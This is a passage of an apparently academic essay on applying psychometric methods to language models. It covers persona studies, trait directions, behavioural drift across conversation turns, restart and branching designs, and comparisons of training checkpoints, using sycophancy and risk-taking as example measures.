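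Serapio-García and colleagues argue that conventional factor analysis does not suit their data, partly because repeating the same 50 descriptions does not produce enough random variation between individuals. They still ran an exploratory factor analysis. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72 percent of the items loaded on the expected factor, compared with less than 45 percent in two weaker models. Even in GPT-4o, factor scores correlated with the ordinary questionnaire scores at .90 for openness but only .41 for extraversion. Larger models seem to come closer to the human structure, and we cannot tell how close current models come from the 2023 models that Sühr and colleagues tested.

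How much the missing factors matter depends on the choice of individual. A researcher can say that one persona is more extraverted than another, in the human sense, only if extraversion is the same thing in models as in people. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this construct equivalence. The missing factors are a serious problem for that claim. They matter less if the weights are the individual. The five factors come from comparisons between people, and by Molenaar's argument they need not appear within one person, let alone within one language model. A model could vary along a few stable dimensions of its own, and Sühr and colleagues suggest looking for them.

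### Knowledge of people as an explanation

Even if the human factors do appear, the model might lack the corresponding traits, because it could be using what it has learned about people. A novelist who invents 200 characters may make the lonely ones less satisfied with life, as lonely people tend to be. Loneliness and satisfaction will then correlate across the characters whether or not the novelist is lonely.

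In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) had language models answer questionnaires as individual Taiwanese university students would. They used 272 students' answers to seven questionnaires, which had 114 items and 16 subscales in total and covered personality, empathy, mood, loneliness and other topics. Each prompt contained one student's answers to one questionnaire, and the model had to answer the other six as that student, with a separate call for each item. Each of the seven questionnaires was used in the prompt in turn. The study tested 14 variants of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned.

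Hsu and colleagues correlated the predicted scores with the students' own scores across the 272 students and compared the results with the correlations in the human data. The larger models reproduced the human pattern more closely but also exaggerated it. They measured the exaggeration with a slope, the average change in the model's correlation per unit of change in the human correlation. The slope was 0.52 for the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model and 1.53 for the largest. At a slope of 1.53, a difference of .20 between two human correlations corresponds to a difference of about .31 between the model's correlations.

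The prompts consist of real people's answers, so the most natural conclusion is that the model has learned how traits go together in people. A correlation between neuroticism and loneliness across these personas doesn't imply that Qwen itself is lonely when it is neurotic. The same limit applies when the prompts describe invented characters. If the model makes flatterers take risks because stories often do, sycophancy and risk-taking will correlate across personas even if they are unrelated in its behavior as an ordinary assistant.

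A predictor with little information would also be expected to exaggerate correlations. Suppose that loneliness and life satisfaction correlate at −.5 in people. Loneliness then accounts for a quarter of the variance in satisfaction, while health, money and much else account for the rest. A model given only a person's loneliness has to predict satisfaction from that alone, so its predictions can correlate with loneliness at close to −1. Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations for measurement error and still found exaggeration in the models with at least 7 billion weights. This explanation is consistent with that result, because the model's predictions leave out more than measurement error.

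Even a statistical formula, which has no attitudes, can reproduce human correlations. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 language models with a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work and their attitudes toward change. The models received profiles of 100 of the employees, with details such as age, role and sector, and answered the survey as those people. For comparison, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a statistical formula to the other 163 employees' answers and used it to draw random answers with similar frequencies and correlations. On a combined measure of similarity to the human data, the formula scored .82, the best language model .81, and the real answers of the same 100 employees .89.

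A persona may affect more than questionnaire answers. Serapio-García and colleagues also wrote prompts that set a trait to one of nine levels, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high, and had four models write social media posts as those characters. Separate software rated the personality expressed in the posts, and its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* reports that chatbots' personality can be reliably tested and precisely shaped.

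The experiment shows that these models can keep to an assigned character in two quite different tasks. But both tasks included the same instruction to be extremely extraverted. If questionnaire scores correlate with the instructed level at .9, for instance, and ratings of the posts correlate with it at .75, the two will correlate at about .68 (.9 × .75) even if nothing else connects them. The human figure of .38 is a poor comparison because few people are extremely high or low on a trait, while the experiment included as many extreme characters as moderate ones. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, where the prompts described characters instead of setting trait levels, the characters' self-reports were consistent but mostly failed to predict behavior in separate calls.

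A researcher could test more directly whether the model's knowledge of people could explain the correlations across personas by asking the model, without any persona, how likely a flatterer is to gamble, then asking the same about many other pairs of behaviors. If the answers match the correlations, that knowledge would be enough to explain them. The researcher would still have to test the assistant to learn about its own dispositions.

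### Differences between personas and between people

Personas that stand in for a population should differ from one another as much as people do, but in most tests they differ less. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined four data sets in which language models had predicted particular people's answers from descriptions of them. For each item, they divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the human answers. The median ratios were 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 in three of the data sets and 0.99 in the fourth, a US political survey. Squaring the first three ratios gives a variance for the predictions of only about 24 to 40 percent of the human variance.

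In one data set, about 2,000 people had answered the same questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues could therefore separate stable differences between people from chance variation in their answers. They subtracted the average answer to each item and then divided the remaining variance into three parts.

| Source of variance | Share | Approximate proportion the model recovered |
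|---|---|---|
| A person's general tendency to answer high or low | 6.4% | One third |
| A person's stable answers to particular items | 54.8% | One tenth |
| Chance variation between the two occasions | 38.8% | None expected |

A person might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. Most stable differences between people were this specific, and the models missed most of them. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of this part of the variance, which means much of it was predictable.

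Personas that lack specific detail can give answers that vary too little and correlate too strongly. Suppose two items each have a variance of 1 in people, with 0.3 from a shared trait and 0.7 from influences specific to each item. Their correlation is 0.3/1 = 0.3. If personas keep all of the shared variance but only a tenth of the specific variance, each item's variance falls to 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 and the correlation rises to 0.3/0.37 = 0.81. A factor analysis would then find one strong factor because the personas are too simple.

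In the Lithuanian survey, one synthetic employee's answers similarly varied less than a real employee's, with a typical standard deviation of 0.79 scale points compared with 1.19. The most general factor also accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the common variance in the model data than in the human data, depending on the questionnaire. On average, 67 percent of subscale pairs in the model data were too closely related to count as distinct by a common standard, compared with 33 percent in the human data.

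Some of the factor structure survived. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared factor loadings using Tucker's coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. For work performance, the models averaged .83, compared with .37 for shuffled items. For work engagement, the models averaged .86, but shuffled items gave .76, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. A high coefficient is therefore weak evidence of a human-like structure unless the researcher also reports the coefficient expected by chance.

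Better descriptions may help with part of the problem. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, report that personas based on structured interviews have more human-like variety and help predict behavior related to personality. But variety can increase while individual personas become less like the people they represent. Ahn and colleagues compared a model with a version that had additional training on human answers. With the additional training, the spread of the model's predictions rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the part of each person's specific answers that it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent of the variance.

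These audits are evidence against using personas as substitutes for people. Personas could still be individuals of another kind, since a character can differ reliably from other characters even if it is simpler than a human being.

### The case for the persona as the individual

A persona is useful as an individual only if its scores remain distinguishable from those of other personas across occasions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran 30 of their profiles 20 times each and calculated the share of variance in scale scores that came from differences between profiles rather than between runs. The share ranged from 52 to 93 percent across the models, with a median of 87 percent. By this measure, most personas were at least as stable as people, for whom the published reference value is 78 percent. The comparison favors the personas, because people retake the test on a different day and in a different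 mood, while each persona received the same prompt again.

The wording around a persona affected its answers much more than the random draw did. When the questionnaire was in English instead of Lithuanian, the average answer to an item changed by 0.26 scale points, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in one language. The order of the answers stayed much the same, with a correlation of .89 between languages. This is closer to the stable pattern, with some variation around it, that a study of one individual needs.

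Stronger evidence would come from inside the model. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a particular weighted combination of them. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues propose using such directions to monitor and control character traits. Hsu and colleagues adapted the method as follows:

1. Write a prompt that contains a full set of answers to all seven questionnaires, with the answers for one subscale at their maximum and the others random.
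2. Have the model process 20 open-ended questions after this prompt, and average its activations.
3. Do the same with the answers for that subscale at their minimum.
4. Subtract the low average from the high one. Repeat the procedure with ten different sets of random answers and average the results, which gives the direction for that trait.

A researcher can then calculate how far the activations lie along a direction at any later point. This could help with the invented two-character model, where the pooled correlation was misleading because the researcher did not know which character appeared in each conversation. If conversations formed separate groups along several trait directions, the researcher could sort them by character and study each character over its own occasions. Hsu and colleagues also cite more recent studies of models' internal representations of emotion, personality and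 moral concepts. Work on an "assistant axis" applies a related idea to the model's default character.

On the instance-persona view, such groups would mark the boundaries between the proposed individuals. But the directions describe traits rather than characters, and every persona on the same weights can use the same directions. Finding a direction for sycophancy therefore fits equally well with treating the weights as the individual and the personas as its occasions. To support treating the persona as the individual, a researcher would have to show that the same character returns to the same region in different conversations and that there are gaps between the regions of different characters.

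Hsu and colleagues found that traits that correlate more strongly in humans have more similar directions, at least in larger models with instruction training. The correlation between direction similarity and human trait correlations was .66 in the largest Qwen model with instruction training, but only .13 in the version without it. That version still exaggerated human correlations in its answers, with a slope of 1.28, so a model can produce human-like patterns without this arrangement of directions. The arrangement may also reflect knowledge of people, since Hsu and colleagues obtained the directions by describing people to the model.

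Directions do allow an experiment that prompts cannot, called steering. The researcher keeps the character and the prompt the same, adds a multiple of the sycophancy direction to the activations, and checks whether the model takes more risks. In an exploratory version with questionnaires, Hsu and colleagues steered one trait at a time in a Llama model and recorded the effects on the others. The pattern of effects correlated at .28 with the correlations between the traits in humans. When they calculated the directions another way, the figure was .14, which was not statistically significant. They stress that even a successful intervention does not establish that the model uses these directions when it answers normally.

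### Variation within the default assistant

The default assistant is the persona of most practical interest and the hardest to study with the usual questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without a persona at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Most items had no variance at any of the three, so the answers could not be factor-analyzed. The researchers then produced some variation by fixing the answer to the first question at one of the five options and letting the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation. The factors found in human data did not appear here either. Any correlations in these data also partly reflect how one answer influences the next.

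An assistant can get the same questionnaire score every time and still behave differently across situations, just as someone who always agrees with "I am sociable" is more sociable at some parties than at others. To measure variation within the assistant, a researcher has to change the situation without assigning a new character, for example by testing sycophancy and risk-taking across 200 ordinary user requests.

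Running the same requests under other personas as well would separate the assistant's own pattern from patterns that all the characters share. For persona *p* in situation *s*, the score on either behavior is

score(*p*, *s*) = overall average + persona(*p*) + situation(*s*) + interaction(*p*, *s*) + random draw

The persona term is the character's usual level of a behavior. It is constant for the assistant, so it can't contribute to a correlation across the assistant's situations. The situation term is a request's effect on all the characters, as when a question about retirement savings makes them all more cautious. The interaction term is how the situation's effect on the assistant differs from its effect on the others. Researchers can separate this term from random variation between runs if they run each combination of persona and situation at least twice. If sycophancy and risk-taking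 correlate across the situation terms, the requests affect both behaviors in all the characters. If they correlate across the assistant's interaction terms, the assistant has a pattern of its own, relative to the characters in the study.

This design assumes that the model stays in the assistant persona throughout. Some requests may bring out another character. A request for a bold investment pitch, for example, might bring out a salesman, and the correlation would then partly reflect a difference between personas. The researcher needs a way to detect such changes without using the sycophancy and risk-taking scores. Otherwise they might attribute every reply that is both flattering and risky to the salesman and discard it, which would remove the correlation the study was meant to measure.

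## Measurements across the turns of a conversation

A single request can change the character a model presents, but the change can also build up over a conversation. To detect gradual change, a researcher has to score the same conversation repeatedly, treating each turn (a user's message and the model's reply) as an occasion. Turns are the kind of occasion most like entries in a human diary, because they have a fixed order and each depends on what came before. If a researcher scores one reply for both sycophancy and risk-taking, the two scores share a context, much as two ratings a person gives in one evening share a mood.

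This dependence also means that 60 replies carry less information than 60 independent observations. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that common methods for evaluating conversations score each turn separately and then treat the scores as independent, which is pseudoreplication. Suppose that two behaviors each correlate at .6 between neighboring turns, and that this correlation is multiplied by .6 with each further turn. In a test of whether the two behaviors are related, 60 turns count as only about 60 × (1 − .6 × .6)/(1 + .6 × .6) = 28 independent ones.

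Stationarity is harder to assume for turns than for days. A diarist forgets most of what happened three weeks ago, and a bad mood usually passes. In a conversation, earlier replies stay in the context word for word, and the context grows with each turn until it reaches a maximum length. The conversation then ends, or the software starts to cut or summarize the oldest messages. The model receives the same input whether the user answers after a minute or a month, so the input never returns to an earlier state. The behavior can still be stationary if the extra text doesn't affect the scores, and several experiments bear on whether it does.

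### Drift away from instructions and from the assistant

In an early demonstration, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each of two copies of one model its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French, and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. To test the second copy at a given round, they went back to that round, replaced the incoming message with a fixed question, and let the model answer again. A short program then scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

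Over 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, the copy gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the other copy's, which it could only have picked up from the messages. Li and colleagues suspected that attention was responsible. In a smaller model, the share of attention on the system prompt was nearly constant within a reply but dropped from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that attention to the prompt and adherence to the instruction decline together. The models are also several generations old.

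More recently, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how the activations of three open models changed during conversations. They first had the models answer the same questions as themselves and as 275 different characters. The assistant axis is the direction in a model's activations from the average of the characters to the default assistant. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user. The activations stayed close to the default assistant when the models helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. So measurements of the same weights can be nearly stationary across turns on one subject and show a clear trend on another.

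The trend may come from the user. Lu and colleagues could predict a reply's position on the axis fairly well from the latest user message alone (*R*² between .53 and .77), but could hardly predict how far the position had moved since the previous reply (*R*² of .10). They conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. If so, the model may respond to any given message in the same way throughout the conversation, and drift only because the messages become more emotional or more probing.

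The regressions don't establish this, however. They pool coding and therapy conversations, so part of the high *R*² reflects differences in subject. They also leave out the model's previous position, the variable that would show carry-over. The low *R*² for changes is weak evidence too, because neighboring messages in a conversation tend to be alike, which leaves little change to predict. A direct test would send the same message after a long emotional conversation and with no prior conversation.

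The software that runs a conversation can also affect drift. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) asked simulated clients about their concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and at intervals during it, then measured how much the meaning of their answers had changed. In all three models tested, the answers changed less when the software relabeled every past message as coming from "self" or "partner" before the model received it. Two laboratories using the same weights and personas could therefore report different amounts of drift because their software labels past messages differently.

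### Stable self-descriptions and fading behavior

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for stability. The researchers gave seven models either no persona or one with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They then ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a partner who asked neutral questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model completed a questionnaire about its own symptoms, and three language models rated the symptoms visible in the conversation so far. Both measures run from 0 to 36.

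Differences between turns explained none of the variance in the self-reports and 1.3 percent of the variance in the observer ratings. But the average observer ratings for two of the personas clearly declined across turns.

| Persona and measure | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High symptoms, self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| High symptoms, observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms, self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
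| Moderate symptoms, observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The 1.3 percent figure is small largely because it is a share of the total variance, and the assigned persona accounts for 80 percent of that because the experimenters deliberately made the personas very different. The analysis also estimates a single turn effect for all the personas, although ratings fell for the high-symptom persona and rose slightly for the low and default ones. The high-symptom persona's fall of 3.5 points is 1.4 times the standard deviation among its conversations at turn 6. That standard deviation then grew from 2.49 to 3.87, more than doubling the variance. These ratings are therefore not stationary in either mean or variance.

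The averages may understate the decline, because the later ratings also cover the earlier turns. If each rating were a simple average over the conversation so far, the last six turns alone would rate about 3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3 = 11.4.

The constant self-reports are easier to explain, because the persona description is still in the prompt at turn 18 and a question about symptoms makes it relevant again. The self-reports show that the model can still use the description, but not how much it shapes the rest of the conversation. They are also of little use for P-technique, because they barely change across turns.

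A follow-up study, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the two measures disagree. It covers 3,952 nine-turn conversations with five models, and most of the analysis concerns simulated students. This time the raters saw only the latest three turns. In the unscripted version, a partner asked open questions about the school day. In the scripted version, the student received fixed questions about a lecture, group work and homework, in random order, with the same two follow-up questions each time.

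For students with high symptoms, the observer ratings fell by 4.0 points in the unscripted conversations and by 0.1 in the scripted ones. Self-reports barely changed in either. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues think that unscripted conversations may move away from situations where inattention could show. A student chatting about the weekend gives the raters little to score, but might still describe losing track of a lecture if asked.

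Lack of opportunity to show a trait could reconcile much of the evidence. A self-report includes direct questions about the trait and a script includes repeated opportunities to show it, while free conversation includes neither. But the script may also bring back a character that would otherwise have faded. A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking the lecture question at the end of an unscripted conversation. A return to the early rating would suggest that the model had lacked the opportunity, while a rating that stayed low would suggest that the character had weakened. Lack of opportunity cannot explain the older result by Li and colleagues, who asked a fixed question at every round and still found a decline.

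### Where long conversations settle

In some conversations, the model's behavior is still changing when the experiment ends. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran unscripted conversations of 28 messages, half of them from a simulated student with ADHD. Raters scored each block of four messages from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It dropped roughly 8 points between the first two blocks, then about 2.4 points per block to the end. Instructions naming the faded behaviors reduced this later rate of decline by 87 percent. The model's weights did not change, so the decline does not mean that the model had lost the ability to play the part.

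Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied where conversations go when two models talk to each other. An attractor is a state that a system moves toward from many different starting points. Ko and Geiping had two copies of a model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, and converted every response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. After they removed the average for each topic, the debates began in much the same region and then separated, with each model's debates moving toward a region of their own. The same pattern appeared when neither copy had a side to defend, and when Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three seeds.

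Their numerical test of this separation is less convincing than the plotted paths and the repeated runs. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's responses around their own center, and treats a value above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance always equals the first model's spread, plus the second model's spread, plus the squared distance between the centers. The ratio is therefore above 1 for any two models whose responses vary at all. Two identical models would score 2, and four of the eight models scored lower than that.

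The partner also affects where a conversation settles. When two different models debated, their final responses were on average 24 percent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, moved about two thirds of the way toward its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, moved about a quarter of the way. Even when a researcher scores only one side, the level that the conversation reaches therefore depends partly on the pairing.

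Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue more generally that drift levels off. At each turn, they measured how far a model's probabilities for the next tokens diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They then related the change in this divergence, *D*, to its current level:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise

They interpret a negative *b* as a restoring force that pulls the divergence back toward −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so this level was 20.4. All six of their published slopes are negative.

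Moving *D*ₜ to the other side gives *D*ₜ₊₁ = *a* + (1 + *b*)*D*ₜ + noise, so the carry-over from one turn to the next is 1 + *b*. If every turn were an independent draw around a fixed level, *b* would be −1 even with no force pulling *D* back to that level. Most of the published slopes are close to −1. One is −2.44, which would imply swings that grow from turn to turn. The conversations in this experiment had only eight turns, and even a random walk usually gives a negative slope in a series that short. The results are compatible with a stable level, but they don't show that a force maintains it, and a slow trend could easily go undetected.

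Leins and colleagues note that the continuing decline they found doesn't directly contradict this. They compared the model's visible behavior with its behavior at the start of the same conversation, not its probabilities with those of another model. In a task such as booking a flight, the partner's requests may also keep reminding the model of its goal.

### Restarting, branching and asking in a copy

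A psychologist gets one record of a person's month. With fixed weights, a researcher can restart a conversation from the same opening as often as the budget allows, with new seeds each time. This makes it possible to separate two things that look alike in a single record. Drift is a change in the score that one would expect at a given turn. Carry-over is the effect of a chance departure from that expected score on later turns. For restart *r* and turn *t*, a simple version is

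*y*ᵣₜ = *m*ₜ + *d*ᵣₜ, where *d*ᵣₜ = φ*d*ᵣ,ₜ₋₁ + *e*ᵣₜ

Here *m*ₜ is the expected score, *d*ᵣₜ is the departure from it, φ is the carry-over and *e*ᵣₜ is new random variation. In one conversation, a rise in sycophancy could be a rise in *m*ₜ or a chance burst of flattery that persisted. Over many restarts, the departures cancel out, so the average at each turn estimates *m*ₜ.

Suppose 200 restarts average 3.0 for sycophancy at turn 1 and 3.8 at turn 20. The drift is 0.8. Suppose also that conversations 1 point above average at turn 10 are, on average, 0.5 above it at turn 11 and 0.25 above it at turn 12. The carry-over is then 0.5. If they instead stayed 0.5 above average however long the conversation lasted, a better explanation would be that the model had adopted different characters in different restarts, as in the invented model with two characters.

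Branching a conversation tests carry-over more directly. The researcher makes copies of a conversation at turn 10, puts a flattering reply in half of them and a plain one in the rest, and continues them all with the same next message. Any average difference at turn 11 must come from the edited reply. Programmers have tools for this, such as the one in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), which saves points in a conversation and keeps the branches from affecting one another.

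A cruder intervention removes all the model's replies from the history, leaving only the user's messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that answers were often about as good with the shortened history as with the full one. In multi-turn mathematics, the answers sometimes improved, presumably because an early mistake no longer interfered. These results concern answer quality, and flattery may carry over differently, but the same deletion would show how much of a model's sycophancy at turn 20 depends on its earlier flattery.

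The user's side needs the same care, because if another language model plays the user, either model may drift. If the researcher uses a fixed script instead, the user's messages cannot respond to the model's replies, and each message always appears at the same position. Shuffling the messages each time the conversation restarts separates the effect of a message from the effect of its position, as the random order of situations did for the simulated students, but only if the messages make sense in any order.

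Copies also let the researcher ask a test question without affecting the rest of the conversation. This is valuable because Kocielnik and colleagues found that a questionnaire changes what a model does next. The student study put its questionnaire in a separate branch and continued the conversation from the earlier history, so the model's answers were not part of the continued conversation. Psychologists can't undo such effects in people, who may start to pay more attention to their mood when they rate it four times a day.

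A question asked in a copy of the conversation still measures what the model would do if someone asked now, rather than its spontaneous behavior. The question may also undo the drift it is supposed to detect. If the latest message matters as much as Lu and colleagues believe, a formal questionnaire during a therapy-like conversation could bring the model back toward the assistant. The researcher should therefore also score the model's reply when the conversation continues without the question.

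Suppose the researcher stops 200 conversations at turn 20, makes two copies of each, and asks the sycophancy question in one copy and the risk question in the other. The two answers come from separate calls, so a correlation between their scores must come from differences between the prompts, which here are the transcripts. The model helped to write those transcripts, so part of the variation comes from its own earlier replies.

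### Testing stationarity turn by turn

With restarts, a researcher can test each part of stationarity separately. Each turn has 200 scores from independent conversations, which give a mean and a variance for that turn. The researcher can compare these across turns, then check whether the dependence between turns 5 and 6 is the same as between turns 45 and 46. For a claim about sycophancy and risk-taking, the covariance between the two should also be the same at every turn. Because every conversation contributes to all the turns, the researcher should compute standard errors by resampling whole conversations.

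Changes in means are much easier to detect than changes in correlations. Suppose a study has 200 conversations, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and scores from the same conversation at two turns correlate at .3. The difference between the two turn averages then has a standard error of √(2 × .7/200), or about .08. A correlation near zero has a standard error of about .07, so two such correlations have to differ by about .2 for the difference to be statistically significant. A study can therefore detect a small drift in sycophancy and still miss a considerable change in how sycophancy relates to risk-taking. The researcher should decide in advance how large a change would matter, because failing to find a change is weak evidence that there is none.

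The meaning of the score may change too. In *ToolTurns* (2026), language models scored between 2 and 16 points lower on the second follow-up request than on the opening one, with most of the loss at the first follow-up. But the model that judged the answers did not see the results of earlier tool calls, so an answer that correctly reused such a result could look unsupported. This can happen only after the first request. In *Stable Personas*, agreement among the raters fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18, which may reflect longer texts, less distinct personas or both. One check is to give the raters equal-length excerpts in random order, without saying which turn each comes from.

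Two unrelated behaviors can correlate over turns because both drift in the same direction. Suppose scores for sycophancy and risk-taking each rise steadily by 2 points over 60 turns, with independent random variation that has a variance of 1. The steady rise has a variance of 2²/12, or about 0.33, so the two scores correlate at 0.33/1.33 = .25. Subtracting each turn's average over the restarts removes this correlation. The shared rise may still be important, for instance to someone who wants to limit the length of conversations. But every restart repeats the same rise, so a researcher would need many different kinds of conversation to learn whether the two behaviors usually rise together.

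### Using only the late turns

Researchers who simulate physical systems often discard the first part of a run, before the system has settled, and analyze the rest. Someone with 60-turn conversations could likewise drop the first 30 turns. This is reasonable if the means, variances and dependence between turns are constant over the last 30, which Epskamp calls being locally stationary. Results from Leins and colleagues suggest that 28 messages can be too few for a conversation to become stationary.

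A flat average can also mislead. A score near the bottom of its scale can't fall much further, and it varies too little to show how it relates to anything else. Lu and colleagues averaged each turn over the conversations that lasted that long, so the late turns may come from an unusual set of conversations. If emotional conversations tend to last longer than practical ones, such an average will drift even when no single conversation does. Comparing only conversations that reach the same length avoids this but leaves out the shorter ones.

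If the late stretch passes these checks, the correlation within it applies to the settled part of long conversations of that kind, not to conversations that end after two questions.

A researcher with many restarts can also avoid assuming stationarity by correlating the two behaviors across restarts at a single turn, such as turn 5. The 200 pairs of scores all come from the same point in the conversation, so drift cannot affect them. But this correlation is between instances and may not hold within any of them, as in the example of the invented model with two characters.

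## Comparisons of checkpoints, training runs and updated versions

A model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation but change during training. Experiments on checkpoints can therefore examine whether a model that becomes more sycophantic during training also becomes more willing to take risks, which experiments that only vary the prompt cannot do.

Training usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and continues with preference training, in which it learns to favor the better of two replies.

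### One developing individual or many related ones

Researchers can treat a training run as one individual and its checkpoints as occasions, as in a study that follows one child from age five to fifteen. A correlation between sycophancy and risk-taking across the checkpoints is then a P-technique result about that run. If they instead treat each checkpoint as an individual, the same correlation is an R-technique result across individuals with a shared history.

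The comparison with a child favors the first reading, but a training run differs from a child in two ways. A researcher can give an early checkpoint another thousand prompts at any time, but can't go back and test a ten-year-old at five. A run can also branch, because a developer can train several models from the same checkpoint. The developers of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, released one series of post-trained checkpoints for ordinary replies and another for long chains of reasoning. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of emotion concepts, used six Olmo checkpoints and left out the reasoning series. Anyone who treats the run as the individual has to decide which branch it continues in.

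Counting each checkpoint as a separate individual makes it easy to overstate the evidence. Neighboring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so 150 checkpoints from one run are far from 150 independent individuals. Saving the weights twice as often would double the count but add very little information.

### Two unrelated rising curves

A model's behavior is non-stationary across training steps because training is meant to change it. Developers also usually vary the size of the adjustments on a schedule, so the pace of change is not constant. Two behaviors that both change with training will correlate across steps even if they are unrelated, as two behaviors that drift over a conversation do.

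In this invented example, both scores rise over six checkpoints, and each deviation is a score's distance from the best-fitting straight line for that behavior.

| Checkpoint | Sycophancy | Deviation | Risk-taking | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1 | 31 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | −3 | 34 | −2 |
| 3 | 42 | 2 | 43 | 1 |
| 4 | 52 | 2 | 47 | −1 |
| 5 | 57 | −3 | 56 | 2 |
| 6 | 71 | 1 | 59 | −1 |

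The sycophancy and risk-taking scores correlate at .98 across checkpoints. This correlation comes entirely from their upward trends, with sycophancy rising by about 10 points per checkpoint and risk-taking by about 6. The deviations from these trends correlate at exactly zero, and the changes from each checkpoint to the next also correlate at zero.

Learning curves are seldom straight. Many rise quickly and then level off, so subtracting a straight line from two such curves leaves a similar hump in both, and the deviations correlate too. A better method is to train several models with the same architecture, data and settings but different seeds, then subtract the average across runs from each run's score at each step. The differences show whether a run that scores above average on sycophancy also tends to score above average on risk-taking.

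But removing the trend can also remove the effect being studied. If rewarding agreeable replies raised both behaviors by the same amount in every run, the deviations from the trend would not show that shared rise. To tell this case from a coincidence, a researcher has to intervene, for example by continuing to train two copies of a checkpoint, one with the agreeable replies in its training data and one without them.

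### What repeated training runs have in common

At the level of single words, the course of training varies little from run to run. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Most came from 18 models they trained, using three architectures and six seeds. The rest came from Pythia models, which EleutherAI released for research on training, and from models of the older GPT-2 type.

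For about 78,000 words in their sentences, they recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to the word. They then used regression to explain these probabilities from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in a large body of text, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. All the models went through three phases, though not at the same steps:

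1. The influence of word frequency rises sharply, and so does that of similar meaning. The preceding four words have no positive influence yet.
2. The influence of frequency falls while that of the preceding four words rises.
3. The changes slow down and the influences begin to settle.

Runs with different seeds hardly differed. In the 18 new models, word probabilities correlated at .93 or more at every measured step from step 80 onward, even between different architectures. But a correlation across thousands of words mostly reflects differences between the words, because any model that has learned some English gives "the" a higher probability than "marzipan". The correlation can therefore stay high while two runs answer many questions differently.

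van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found exactly this kind of difference. They extended the Pythia collection to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run. The seeds determined the initial weights and how the training text was shuffled into batches. Among runs of the same size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar, but the answers to individual questions agreed only moderately. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

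κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which was about .5 between finished runs. If two runs spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25 percent of questions by chance, and a κ of .5 would mean that they agree on 62.5 percent. A run's accuracy therefore seems to belong largely to its recipe, while many of its particular answers belong to that run alone. These are small models, and when a model barely knows the answer, slight differences in the weights may decide which option it picks.

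Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how well each run's final answers agreed with its earlier ones, which gives a way to compare the two readings of a checkpoint series. Agreement stayed near .5 between about steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 143,000, so a run at step 10,000 resembled its finished version about as much as two finished runs resembled each other. Because agreement rose later, treating the run as one lasting individual is easier to defend over the last part of training than over the whole.

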